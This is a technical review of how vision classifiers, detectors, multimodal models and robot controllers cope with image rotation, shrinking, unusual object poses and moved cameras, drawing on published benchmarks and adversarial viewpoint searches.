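Roll is the ordinary rotation discussed so far. Developers often include it in data augmentation, which may be why the networks handle it best. Pitch and yaw change the perspective, and the proofs mostly fail for them. The proofs also fail more often as the range of angles widens. On MNIST, the certified share for yaw was 76% at one degree, 25% at five degrees and zero at ten.

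The zeros for traffic signs don't measure how often the networks fail, because the verifier ran out of time on 178 of about 600 sign problems, counting the tests in which the camera changed position, and the pixel bounds again include images that no camera would take. Filling the black borders with reflected image content gave the same result, so the borders didn't cause the zeros. Durand and colleagues note that these sign networks had already shown little robustness to simple pixel noise.

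They also tested a classifier that tells pilots whether the runway is visible, to help them decide whether to continue landing. Its developers hadn't trained it for robustness. Super-DeepG certified 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. An aircraft on approach moves and rotates far more than this. Super-DeepG so far covers only classifiers, so Cohen and colleagues, who are also working towards certified runway detection, name object detectors as their next step.

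## Image scale and recognition in twenty classifiers

Rotating a photograph preserves nearly all its detail, but shrinking it removes detail, so every classifier must fail at some size. In *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, Kirupakaran (2026) measured how soon 20 classifiers fail as images shrink and looked for a property of the classifiers that predicts this.

Kirupakaran tested the 20 models, which come from seven families, on ImageNet's validation images. ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional, while ViT and Swin are transformers. All 20 are ordinary models pretrained on ImageNet, with 3.5 to 88.6 million weights.

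### From an accuracy curve to a characteristic scale

Let s be the relative scale of an image, so that s = 1 is the reference size and s = 0.5 is half the width and height. Testing a model at many values of s gives a curve of accuracy against scale, A(s). Dividing by the accuracy at full size gives the share of accuracy that the model keeps:

R(s) = A(s) / A(1).

The characteristic scale S is the smallest s at which R(s) reaches a fixed threshold τ. A smaller S means the model tolerates more shrinking.

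Older figures for ResNet-50 show how this works. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) measured accuracies of 77.0% at 224 pixels, 65.4% at 128 and 29.4% at 64, so the model kept 85% of its 224-pixel accuracy at 128 pixels and 38% at 64. If τ is 80%, the smallest of these sizes that qualifies is 128 pixels, and S is 128/224, or 0.57. If τ is 30%, 64 pixels qualifies, and S is 0.29. Kirupakaran doesn't state the value of τ or the method of shrinking, so an engineer can use the published scales to rank the 20 models but not to determine how small an image may safely get.

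More accurate models tolerated more shrinking. The correlation between full-size accuracy and characteristic scale was r = −0.890, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.961 to −0.776. Leaving out any one model kept r between −0.914 and −0.857. The best straight line, with accuracy A written as a fraction, is

S = 1.639 − 1.282A.

For a model with 76% accuracy, the line gives a scale of 0.665 (1.639 − 1.282 × 0.76), or an image about 149 pixels wide if the reference size is 224. At 84% accuracy, it gives 0.562, or 126 pixels. The line can't hold below about 50% accuracy, where it gives a scale above 1, which the definition doesn't allow.

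Accuracy explains 79.2% of the variation in S. The number of weights alone explains 37.3%, but larger models also tend to be more accurate, and adding the number of weights to accuracy raises the explained share only to 79.3%. At equal accuracy, the predicted S differs by at most 0.02 between the smallest and largest models, while a difference of ten points in accuracy changes it by 0.13.

Architecture family made no significant difference either, though this is a weak test because Swin and ViT have one model each. The stability of a model's internal representation as the image shrank was also almost uncorrelated with the outcome (r = −0.003).

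### Does accuracy cause scale tolerance?

Kirupakaran subtracts the S that the line predicts from the S observed for each model, and describes a positive difference as greater tolerance than expected. This is backwards, because the paper defines a larger S as less tolerance. Swin-T has the largest positive difference, +0.057, so it needs an image about 13 pixels wider than its accuracy would predict. MobileNetV2, at −0.055, is more tolerant than predicted.

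The correlation alone doesn't show that raising a model's accuracy will make it more tolerant, because a better training procedure could improve both. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025), which tested 66 versions of vision-language models, also provides some evidence against a direct causal link. The researchers shrank images to between 16 and 128 pixels, enlarged them to the model's input size and had the model match them to class names.

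Larger models kept more of their accuracy. This agrees with Kirupakaran's result for the number of weights alone, because Pathak and colleagues didn't compare models of equal accuracy. But models built for larger input images, which are often used to raise accuracy, were generally less robust than their 224-pixel counterparts.

Pathak and colleagues also added about two million trainable weights to the model MetaCLIP, leaving its original weights unchanged. They trained the new weights to make the model's description of a shrunken image match its description of the full-size one. Accuracy rose from 23.4% to 30.2% at 16 pixels but fell from 69.4% to 67.9% at full size.

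The finding about the number of weights also covers a narrow range of sizes. Touvron and colleagues already used a classifier with 829 million weights in 2019, more than nine times as many as the largest of the 20.

### Lost detail and mismatched sizes

Shrinking an image can cause a network to misclassify it by removing the detail that distinguishes one class from another. No network can recover that detail, although it may still classify well from what is left. Shrinking can also cause errors when enough detail remains, because the object appears at a size that was rare in the training images. Developers can correct this mismatch.

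Pathak and colleagues shrank each image and then enlarged it, which restored the object's size in the network's input, so their method mostly isolates the loss of detail. EVA-CLIP, one of the most robust models they tested, averaged 69.6% accuracy over 15 datasets at full size, 65.2% at 64 pixels, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. It therefore kept 94% of its accuracy at 64 pixels, while ResNet-50, which received its 64-pixel images without enlargement, kept 38%. The comparison is rough because the models and datasets differ, but it suggests that a 64-pixel image still contains most of what a classifier needs and that much of ResNet-50's loss came from the mismatch in object size.

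At 16 pixels, the detail is gone. Pathak and colleagues tried five super-resolution programs, which enlarge an image and fill in plausible detail. All five lowered EVA-CLIP's accuracy, from 25.0% to between 8.8% and 20.9%.

A mismatch can arise even when developers train and test at the same resolution. Training usually crops a random part of each photograph and enlarges it, while testing uses most of the photograph. Touvron and colleagues calculated the effect on an object's apparent size:

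size in testing / size in training = 1.15σ.

σ, which varies from 0.28 to 1, is the width of the training crop as a fraction of the photograph's width. The 1.15 comes from the usual resizing in testing. The ratio averages about 0.80, so objects look about 20% smaller in testing than in training.

Using larger test images makes up for this. ResNet-50, trained at 224 pixels, did best at 288:

| Test size in pixels | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
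|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

Accuracy falls again above 288 pixels even though larger images contain more detail, partly because image size affects the numbers that reach the network's last layer. ResNet-50 averages each filter's responses over a grid of 7 by 7 positions for a 224-pixel image, but only 2 by 2 for a 64-pixel image. With so few positions, 29.8% of the averages are zero, compared with 0.5% at 224 pixels, and the last layer wasn't trained on such inputs. Retraining only the end of the network on 384-pixel images raised accuracy at that size from 77.7% to 79.0%. The images contained the same detail as before, so the gain came from correcting the mismatch between the last layer and its inputs.

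### Training at several sizes, pyramids and equivariant layers

The simplest remedy is multi-scale training, which shows the network the same images at several sizes. When Pathak and colleagues trained their additions on images of 16 to 128 pixels, EVA-CLIP's robustness at 16 pixels improved more than when they used only images of 16 to 32 pixels.

*Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) reports that training one network at several resolutions together tends to raise accuracy at the higher resolutions and lower it at the lowest. Objects look smaller in testing than in training, so the low-resolution training images supply the small objects that high-resolution tests contain. No training images supply the even smaller objects in the lowest-resolution tests. Both effects weakened when the researchers reduced the difference in object size between training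 and testing.

A detector has to handle objects of many sizes in one image. Its network downsamples the image repeatedly, producing maps with one position for every 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels in each direction. A pedestrian 29 pixels tall is about seven positions tall on the finest of these maps and less than one on the coarsest. But the coarse maps are more useful for telling kinds of object apart, because each position draws on a larger part of the image. A feature pyramid enlarges the coarse maps and merges them with the finer ones, so the detector can look for small objects using both fine detail and context.

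Many detectors leave out the finest map to save computation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried putting it back in *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection*. They measured average precision, which ranks a detector's boxes by confidence and averages the share of correct boxes as the detector finds more of the objects. The usual version averages this over required overlaps from 50% to 95%. On aerial photographs, merging the raw finest map into the next one lowered the score from 32.1 to 31.1 out of 100, because the map also responds to edges and textures in the background. First adding information from the coarser map to the finest one raised the score to 32.7, and their complete method reached 33.5.

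Scale-equivariant layers build the response to size into the network. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, apply the same learned filters at six widths, each √2 times the one before. If F(x, σ) is the response to image x with filters of width σ, and x′ is the image enlarged k times, then at matching positions

F(x′, kσ) = F(x, σ).

When an object grows by √2, its response moves to the next width. The maximum over all widths stays the same, so the network as a whole is invariant to the change in size. This is exact only if the image is continuous rather than made of pixels, the enlargement matches the spacing of the widths, and the required width is available.

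Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained the network on photographs of animals and vehicles at one size, then tested it at sizes from half to double. Accuracy was 88 to 90% at the training size and didn't drop at double size with the best ways of combining the filter widths. At half size it fell by up to 9 to 11.5 points. Networks with a single filter width lost accuracy sharply in both directions.

Enlarging an image removes no detail, so it was the mismatch that made the single-width networks lose accuracy on enlarged images. The equivariant design eliminated that mismatch. Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute the remaining loss at half size mainly to the coarse pixel grid, and possibly to the mirrored borders they added to the smaller images.

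### Small objects on the road

In driving, scale becomes a matter of distance. An object of height H metres at a distance of D metres has a height in pixels of

h = FH / D,

where F is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. One of the thermal cameras that Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026) used for the driving dataset in *Descriptor* has an F of about 824. An adult 1.75 metres tall is therefore 29 pixels tall at 50 metres, and a child of one metre is about 16. Arbez and colleagues take 50 metres as the shortest distance at which automatic braking must detect a person from a car travelling at 100 km/h, assuming almost no reaction time. More than 35% of the people labelled in their test images are 29 pixels tall or smaller.

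A detector that needs 58 pixels instead of 29 would find the same adult at 25 metres instead of 50. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers the 25-metre difference in 0.9 seconds.

In *Telescope*, Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report that loaded trucks need 150 to 200 metres to stop from highway speed. They tested detectors on TruckDrive, a highway benchmark with labelled objects up to a kilometre away. They calculated each object's distance from the height of its box and the typical height of its class, so within a class, each distance band corresponds to a range of pixel heights. The second column gives the approximate pixel height of a 1.75-metre adult, assuming a focal length of about 3,300 pixels. The scores are average precision, averaged over classes.

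| Distance | Height of an adult in the camera image | YOLO11x | RFLA | Telescope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 m | over 116 pixels | 42.1 | 50.1 | 60.8 |
| 50–150 m | 39–116 pixels | 21.8 | 32.0 | 50.7 |
| 150–250 m | 23–39 pixels | 13.4 | 23.9 | 33.5 |
| Over 250 m | under 23 pixels | 11.7 | 18.5 | 32.6 |

YOLO11x is a widely used general detector, and RFLA is designed for small objects. The detectors probably worked with smaller heights than these, because Ewen and colleagues used 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images in the experiments.

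Telescope, the paper's own detector, uses a small copy of the image to find the region with distant objects. It then magnifies that region from the full-resolution image, preserving detail that ordinary shrinking would discard, and compresses the surroundings. Without the magnification, the same detector scored 69.2 on objects within 50 metres and 29.2 on those beyond 250. Magnification raised the long-range score by 3.4 points and lowered the short-range score by 8.4. Most of Telescope's lead over RFLA at long range comes from a stronger pretrained network and a better training method.

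These scores decline partly because they penalize the same placement error more on small objects, so they can't be read as miss rates. If a detector places a box two pixels too far to the side, the overlap is 96% for an object 100 pixels wide but 67% for one 10 pixels wide. The first box passes every overlap threshold, but the second fails the stricter ones even though the detector has found the object.

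The newest detectors still score lower on small objects. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues' best detector scored 38.7 overall on SODA-D, another driving benchmark, but 21.4 on the smallest category of objects.

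## Objects in unusual poses, as seen by people, classifiers and multimodal models

Turning an object, unlike resizing a photograph of it, brings a different side into view. Researchers therefore usually test this with a three-dimensional computer model of an object, such as a fire engine, which a graphics program can draw from any angle. In 2018, standard classifiers failed on nearly all the random views that researchers made this way. By 2024, one family of multimodal models, which take both images and text as input, could tell turned objects apart about as well as people.

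### Familiar objects at random angles

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about 100 3D computer models of objects and kept the best 30. Each belonged to a different ImageNet class that occurs in traffic, such as school bus or traffic light. They first checked that a classifier could recognise pictures rendered from these models. The convolutional network Inception-v3 got 83% of the pictures right when the objects were upright and shown facing 12 evenly spaced directions at each of three distances. It got 77% of ImageNet's photographs right.

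They then placed each object in random poses, each defined by six numbers, three for rotation and three for position. Inception-v3 recognised the median object in only 3.09% of its poses. Distance as well as rotation contributed to this low rate, because the random poses put objects several times as far from the camera as the first test had, and the correct answers were mostly for nearby objects.

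To separate the effects of the six pose numbers, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses of each object in which the network had recognised it. They changed one number at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives medians.

| What changes | Share of changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Turn about the vertical axis (yaw) | 69% | 10.3° |
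| Tilt forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Tilt to the side (roll) | 81% | 9.2° |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

The smallest angles are probably a little too high. A hundred random angles on a full circle are 3.6 degrees apart on average, so the network may fail at a smaller turn that the test didn't include.

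Poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 in 99.9% and 99.4% of cases. This overlap is less informative than it looks, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of random poses. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, is more informative. It misclassified 75.5% of those poses that had fooled Inception-v3.

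Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, kept the distance fixed and tested 38 newer networks. They turned 17 objects about one axis at a time and rendered 27,540 pictures against three backgrounds. Average accuracy on these pictures was 29.5 points lower than on the same objects within 10 degrees of upright. The drop ranged from 14.5 points, for a version of EfficientNet pretrained on 300 million images, to 45.5 points. More training data generally helped, while the choice between convolutional networks and transformers made little difference.

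All the networks did worst when the object was rotated 90 degrees out of the picture plane. The best EfficientNet's training data included rotated photographs, and the network performed very well when Abbas and Deny rotated the whole picture. It still lost accuracy when they rotated only the object, so the augmentation that works for flat rotations doesn't fully carry over to rotations in depth.

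Changes of pose and size also compound. Abbas and Deny modelled the chance of recognising an object that is both turned and resized as the product of the chances for each change alone. For example, a network that recognises 80% of turned objects and 90% of resized ones would recognise 72% of objects with both changes. This model predicted most networks' results well. When objects were rotated about all three axes and resized, even the best network's accuracy fell to about 75%.

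The losses were much smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. The networks' accuracy on these frames was on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten classes, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on both. Abbas and Deny suggest that people who walk around an object don't film it from every unusual angle. The rendered tests are therefore a better guide to how a network handles an overturned vehicle than to how often it will fail on a normal day.

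### People and networks on the same pictures

Abbas and Deny judged that a person would have avoided some of the best network's errors, such as mistaking a tank for a shield, but they didn't test any people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) did test people, in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*.

The objects came from 51 ImageNet classes, leaving out things like balls, which look the same from every side. Each object was rendered in 180 random rotations, and EfficientNet, the best network from the earlier study, was run on all of them. The test set included an upright picture of each object, a rotated picture that EfficientNet had recognised and, where there was one, a rotated picture that it hadn't. EfficientNet made no errors on six objects, so the set had 51 upright pictures, 51 rotated pictures that it got right and 45 that it got wrong, or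 147 in all.

Each picture came with two names to choose from. The wrong name was EfficientNet's incorrect prediction or, if EfficientNet had been right, usually its second-ranked prediction. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Twenty-four people took the test, half seeing each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Flickering coloured squares followed each picture for half a second to interrupt the brain's processing of it. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit, taking two seconds per picture on average. Ollikka and colleagues gave the same choices to five image classifiers, not including EfficientNet, and to seven vision-language models.

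| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
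| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With two choices, guessing gives 50%, so SWAG's 70.1% is a weak result, and Claude 3 Opus did worse than guessing. If a viewer knows a share k of the objects and guesses the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus one. SWAG's accuracy then corresponds to knowing about 40% of the rotated objects, while the 98.9% accuracy that people reached with unlimited time corresponds to knowing about 98%. The formula is only a rough guide, because the wrong names were ones a network had scored highly, not neutral alternatives.

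Choosing pictures by one network's errors is unfair to other networks with the same weaknesses. The five classifiers shared EfficientNet's weaknesses, averaging 80.0% correct on the rotated pictures it had recognised and 54.2% on the others. Ollikka and colleagues therefore also compared people and classifiers on only the pictures EfficientNet had recognised. People were nearly 100% correct, and SWAG, again the best classifier, reached 82%. If anything, this comparison favours the classifiers, since a strong network had already recognised every picture.

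The selection exaggerates the gap. EfficientNet had failed on nearly half of the rotated pictures in the test, whereas Ollikka and colleagues put its failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If the test had contained that proportion of difficult pictures, the five classifiers would have averaged about 76% accuracy instead of 67%.

Gemini's scores are harder to interpret. Vision-language models, like people, are given the two names along with the picture, while a classifier has to score all thousand of its classes. This advantage doesn't explain why Gemini did better than GPT-4o and both Claude models, which also had it. Gemini may have had more rotated objects in its training data, or even these particular ones, because the computer models of them were available online. Google has published too little about the training to settle this. Scores also changed slightly with the wording of the question.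 On the pictures that EfficientNet had got wrong, a different prompt lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

### What the time limit shows about mechanism

With 40 milliseconds of viewing time, people lost 29 points of accuracy on rotated objects but only 8 on upright ones. With 150 milliseconds, they lost none on upright objects but still lost 10 points on rotated ones. People evidently need more time to recognise a rotated object than an upright one.

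The experiment doesn't show what the brain does with that time, but Ollikka and colleagues discuss three possibilities. The brain may be collecting more evidence, since signals from the eye are noisy and some kinds of detail arrive later than others. Later visual areas may be sending signals back to earlier ones (recurrent processing). Or other parts of the brain may be involved, for example by directing the eyes to one part of the object after another. That last process is thought to start only after about 150 milliseconds, so it can't explain why people did so much better at 150 milliseconds than at 40. The results fit either of the other two explanations, which may describe the same process.

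Nor do the similar scores of classifiers and hurried people mean that both work alike. To compare their errors, Ollikka and colleagues calculated

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two viewers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 58% of pictures by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they agree on 79%, which is halfway from 58% to 100%, κ is 0.5. The classifiers' errors matched each other significantly more closely than they matched the errors of people who had 40 milliseconds to look. Those people also did about equally well on the pictures that EfficientNet had recognised and the ones it hadn't.

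Some of the difference may be due to guessing, because a person who has barely seen a picture makes errors that match nobody else's. But individual pictures also suggest that people and classifiers use different cues. All five classifiers took a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it by its overall shape. The classifiers did recognise a jellyfish that most people got wrong. Its outline could equally be a lampshade's, and the classifiers seem to have used the pattern on its surface. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that hurried people rely more on structure and classifiers more on detail. They add that a proper test would have to vary an object's texture and shape separately.

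### Searching for viewpoints that fail

Testing a network on random viewpoints shows how often it fails but can miss the views it handles worst. Finding those views is the same kind of problem as finding the worst rotation of a flat photograph, except that the camera can move in more ways and each attempt requires a new rendering.

One method is CMA-Search, from Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting*. It starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly and describes the camera by ten numbers, which give its position, the point it looks at, its tilt and its field of view. The program then proceeds as follows:

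1. Draw a batch of camera settings from a bell curve centred on the current ones.
2. Render the object with each setting and run the network on the results.
3. Stop if the network misclassifies any of them.
4. Otherwise, keep the settings that came closest to causing an error, move and reshape the bell curve to fit them, and repeat, up to 15 times.

The method needs no access to the network's weights. Madan and colleagues used it to test a common explanation for such failures, that photographers show objects from only a few sides. They trained networks on about half a million rendered pictures of 440 objects, with camera positions and lighting drawn evenly from the whole range, and limited the search to the same range. The results below come from a later version of the paper, *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021). The middle column is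 the share of correctly classified pictures for which the search found an error nearby.

| Network | Accuracy on new objects | Error found nearby | Average camera change, as a share of its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 70% | 71% | 1.8% |
| Zhang's blurred network | 74% | 45% | 2.3% |
| Chaman and Dokmanić's shift-invariant network | 72% | 53% | 2.2% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 59% | 85% | 1.3% |

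Uneven training views can't be the whole explanation, since training showed every side of the objects equally often. Designs that resist shifts helped, but the search still found errors for about half of their pictures. However, these networks were already weak. ResNet18 misclassified 30% of randomly chosen pictures of new objects, so it isn't surprising that many correct answers had an error close by. The objects also had no natural colours or textures. Madan and colleagues found similar failures near ImageNet photographs, using a program that estimates slightly shifted views from a single picture, but they give only examples, with no failure rate.

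In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) extended the search to real objects, for which no computer model exists. They photographed an object from about 100 positions and used the pictures to train a neural radiance field, a small network that gives the colour and density at any point in space, as seen from any direction. A program can then calculate the image from a new camera position by following the line of sight for each pixel.

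The search doesn't look for a single worst viewpoint. It looks for a spread of viewpoints, described by a probability distribution p, and tries to solve

maximise E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λH(p) over p.

v stands for six numbers that describe the camera's rotation and position, R(v) is the rendered picture, f is the network, y is the correct label and L is the loss. E is the average over viewpoints drawn from the distribution p. H is the entropy of p, which is larger when p is wider, and λ is the weight given to it. Without the entropy term, p would shrink to a single point.

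Dong and colleagues wanted a wide distribution of viewpoints for practical reasons. Nobody can place a real camera at exactly the calculated spot, and a single viewpoint might fool the network only because of small rendering errors in the radiance field.

Dong and colleagues tested this on computer models of 100 objects, for which they could also render the true view. Random viewpoints fooled ResNet-50 54% of the time, and viewpoints drawn from the distribution found by the search fooled it 89% of the time. The distribution's central viewpoint fooled it on 98% of objects, or 91% when the true view was rendered from that point. Without the entropy term, the true-view figure was 87%. The term made more difference for a vision transformer, raising the figure from 77% to 88%. Most of the effect came from turning the camera. When only the camera's position changed, the true view fooled ResNet-50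 on only 46% of objects.

### Training on difficult viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues had already tried to fix this in 2018 by retraining AlexNet on the original photographs together with misclassified poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. But the network learned little about classes such as fire engines or buses in general, and its error rate on seven other objects from the same classes was still 89.2%.

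Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used more objects and a better search. Their collection has ten computer models for each of 100 ImageNet classes, nine for training and one for testing. Their method, VIAT, is a form of adversarial training:

1. Train a radiance field for each object.
2. Search for viewpoints on which the current network does badly. The distribution is a mixture of 15 bell curves instead of one, because the bad viewpoints lie in several separate regions.
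3. Render pictures from these viewpoints and mix them with ordinary photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32.
4. Adjust the network's weights on the mixture, update the search for one object in each class, and repeat.

Searching again for difficult viewpoints for every object in every round would take too long. Ruan and colleagues found that classifiers tend to fail on objects of the same class at similar angles, so their program sometimes renders one sofa from viewpoints found for another. This also keeps the training pictures varied.

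The table gives accuracy on photographs and on difficult viewpoints of the 100 test objects.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, difficult viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, difficult viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With renderings from common viewpoints | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| With renderings from random viewpoints | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
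| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT did much better than training on random viewpoints, and it barely reduced accuracy on photographs. The improvement carried over to objects the network hadn't seen, which didn't happen in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that VIAT's training set had nine objects per class instead of one.

VIAT helped far less on real photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, and from 64.7% to 66.0% on the videos of people walking around objects. The gains were smaller partly because real photographs contain fewer extreme viewpoints. But the network still misclassified most of the ObjectNet photographs, and it may partly have learned to deal with the look of rendered pictures.

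Accuracy on another set of real videos was very uneven across classes. The ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 97.7% of mugs but only 38.8% of chairs. After VIAT, the figures were 99.1% and 39.8%. The largest gain was for cameras, from 81.4% to 86.9%.

Ruan and colleagues also published a benchmark of about 100,000 difficult views, on which the best of 40 existing models scored 29.4% and their own transformer scored 75.5%. The comparison is probably unfair to the other models, because VIAT's training objects appear to have been drawn from the benchmark's 1,000 objects. The held-out results in the table are better evidence. An extended version of the work, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds a method for certifying a network's robustness to viewpoint changes.

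Madan and colleagues are more pessimistic about this kind of remedy. They added 20,000 failures to the training data, and their search still found an error near every correctly classified example. But that experiment used artificial lists of 100 numbers rather than pictures, so it doesn't contradict VIAT's results.

### Knowing which way up a picture is

A network can recognise a rotated object without detecting the rotation. A network that was perfectly invariant to rotation would give the same output for every orientation of a picture, so its output couldn't show which way up the picture was. But a robot arm with a camera on its wrist needs to recognise a tool and also detect how its view of the tool has rotated.

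In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested this second ability on 350 photographs of people, everyday scenes and landscapes. They cropped each one to a square, so that its shape wouldn't reveal the rotation, and rotated it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise. The model had to choose among the four angles, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. They removed pictures whose orientation people couldn't tell, such as a table photographed from directly above.

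The largest models were tested on only 50 of the pictures, which Niu and colleagues had chosen because the orientation was less obvious. Three people took the same test.

| Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
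| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

With 50 pictures per orientation, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the order of the top three models means little. The gap between them and people on sideways pictures is far larger than that margin. All the models are from 2024 and 2025, and their scores may not apply to their successors.

The perfect scores at 0 degrees are weak evidence that a model can judge orientation, because a model that calls every picture upright would get them too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, comes close to calling every upside-down picture upright, and recognised only 3% of them as upside down.

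On sideways pictures, GPT-5 scores 50%, o3 46.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, averaged over the 90 and 270 degree rotations. A model that always detected that a picture was on its side but guessed the direction would average 50%. GPT-4o fits this description well. When Niu and colleagues asked it only whether a picture had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" about 85% of the time, regardless of the true direction, and was right in 48% of cases.

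Confusion between the two sideways directions doesn't fully explain GPT-5's errors. GPT-5 did considerably better when it had to choose only between those two directions than when it had all four options. Many of its errors came from confusing sideways pictures with upright or upside-down ones.

Ollikka and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which picked the right name for 84.8% of rotated objects. The two scores can't be compared directly because the tests used different pictures and different numbers of choices, but a model can evidently name most rotated objects correctly and still be unable to tell which way they are rotated.

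Descriptions of the scene, depth maps and outlines of the objects did not consistently improve accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help consistently either, and often raised the score for one sideways direction while lowering it for the other. Niu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs, which raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%. On sideways pictures, its accuracy for each direction repeatedly rose and fell, improving for one whenever it got worse for the other.

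Voting worked better. The program rotates the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, runs the model on each copy, subtracts the added rotation from each output and takes the majority. Suppose the model recognises upright and upside-down pictures but outputs 90 for anything sideways. If the picture is at 270 degrees, the four copies are at 270, 0, 90 and 180 degrees, and the model outputs 90, 0, 90 and 180. Subtracting the added rotations (and adding 360 to negative results) gives votes of 90, 270, 270 and 270, so the majority is correct.

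Voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 21% to 86% at 270 degrees and from 65% to 88% at 90 degrees, but lowered it from 85% to 80% at 180 degrees. With voting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 52% and 56% at every angle, a large gain for upside-down pictures but a loss of 41 points for upright ones. Voting needs four runs of the model per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance. A camera on a moving arm can stop at any angle, and distinguishing steps of ten degrees in the same way would take 36 runs.

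## Robot controllers when the camera is moved

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". It outputs a short series of movements, each specifying how to shift and turn the gripper and whether to open or close it. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, train it on recordings of many robots, and then fine-tune it on a few dozen demonstrations of each task. The camera that watches the scene usually stays in one place in those demonstrations.

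If someone later moves the camera, the objects and the arm stay where they were, so the correct movement doesn't change. Moving the camera is therefore a nuisance transformation, but it causes many VLAs to fail.

### The LIBERO-Plus benchmark

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns its 40 evaluation tasks into 10,030 variants, each changing one of seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. Under the official procedure, which *DIVA* (2026) describes, the model trains only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and attempts each variant once. The score is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task.

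In 1,599 of the variants, the outside camera moves back to as much as twice its original distance, moves around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or stays in place and turns by 2 to 10 degrees. These variants don't change the second camera that many robots have on the wrist.

The table gives success rates for five of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested, and the average of all ten.

| Model | Original scene | Camera changed | Background changed |
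|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 80.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 78.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1% | 59.7% | 92.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Average of ten models | 90.6% | 28.5% | 67.5% |

The often-quoted fall from over 90% to below 30% is accurate on average, but results vary widely between models. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is hard to accept when the camera has moved 75 degrees around the table. Before publishing the benchmark, they removed variants that most models had solved, so scores on the final version are slightly lower (13.8% for π0).

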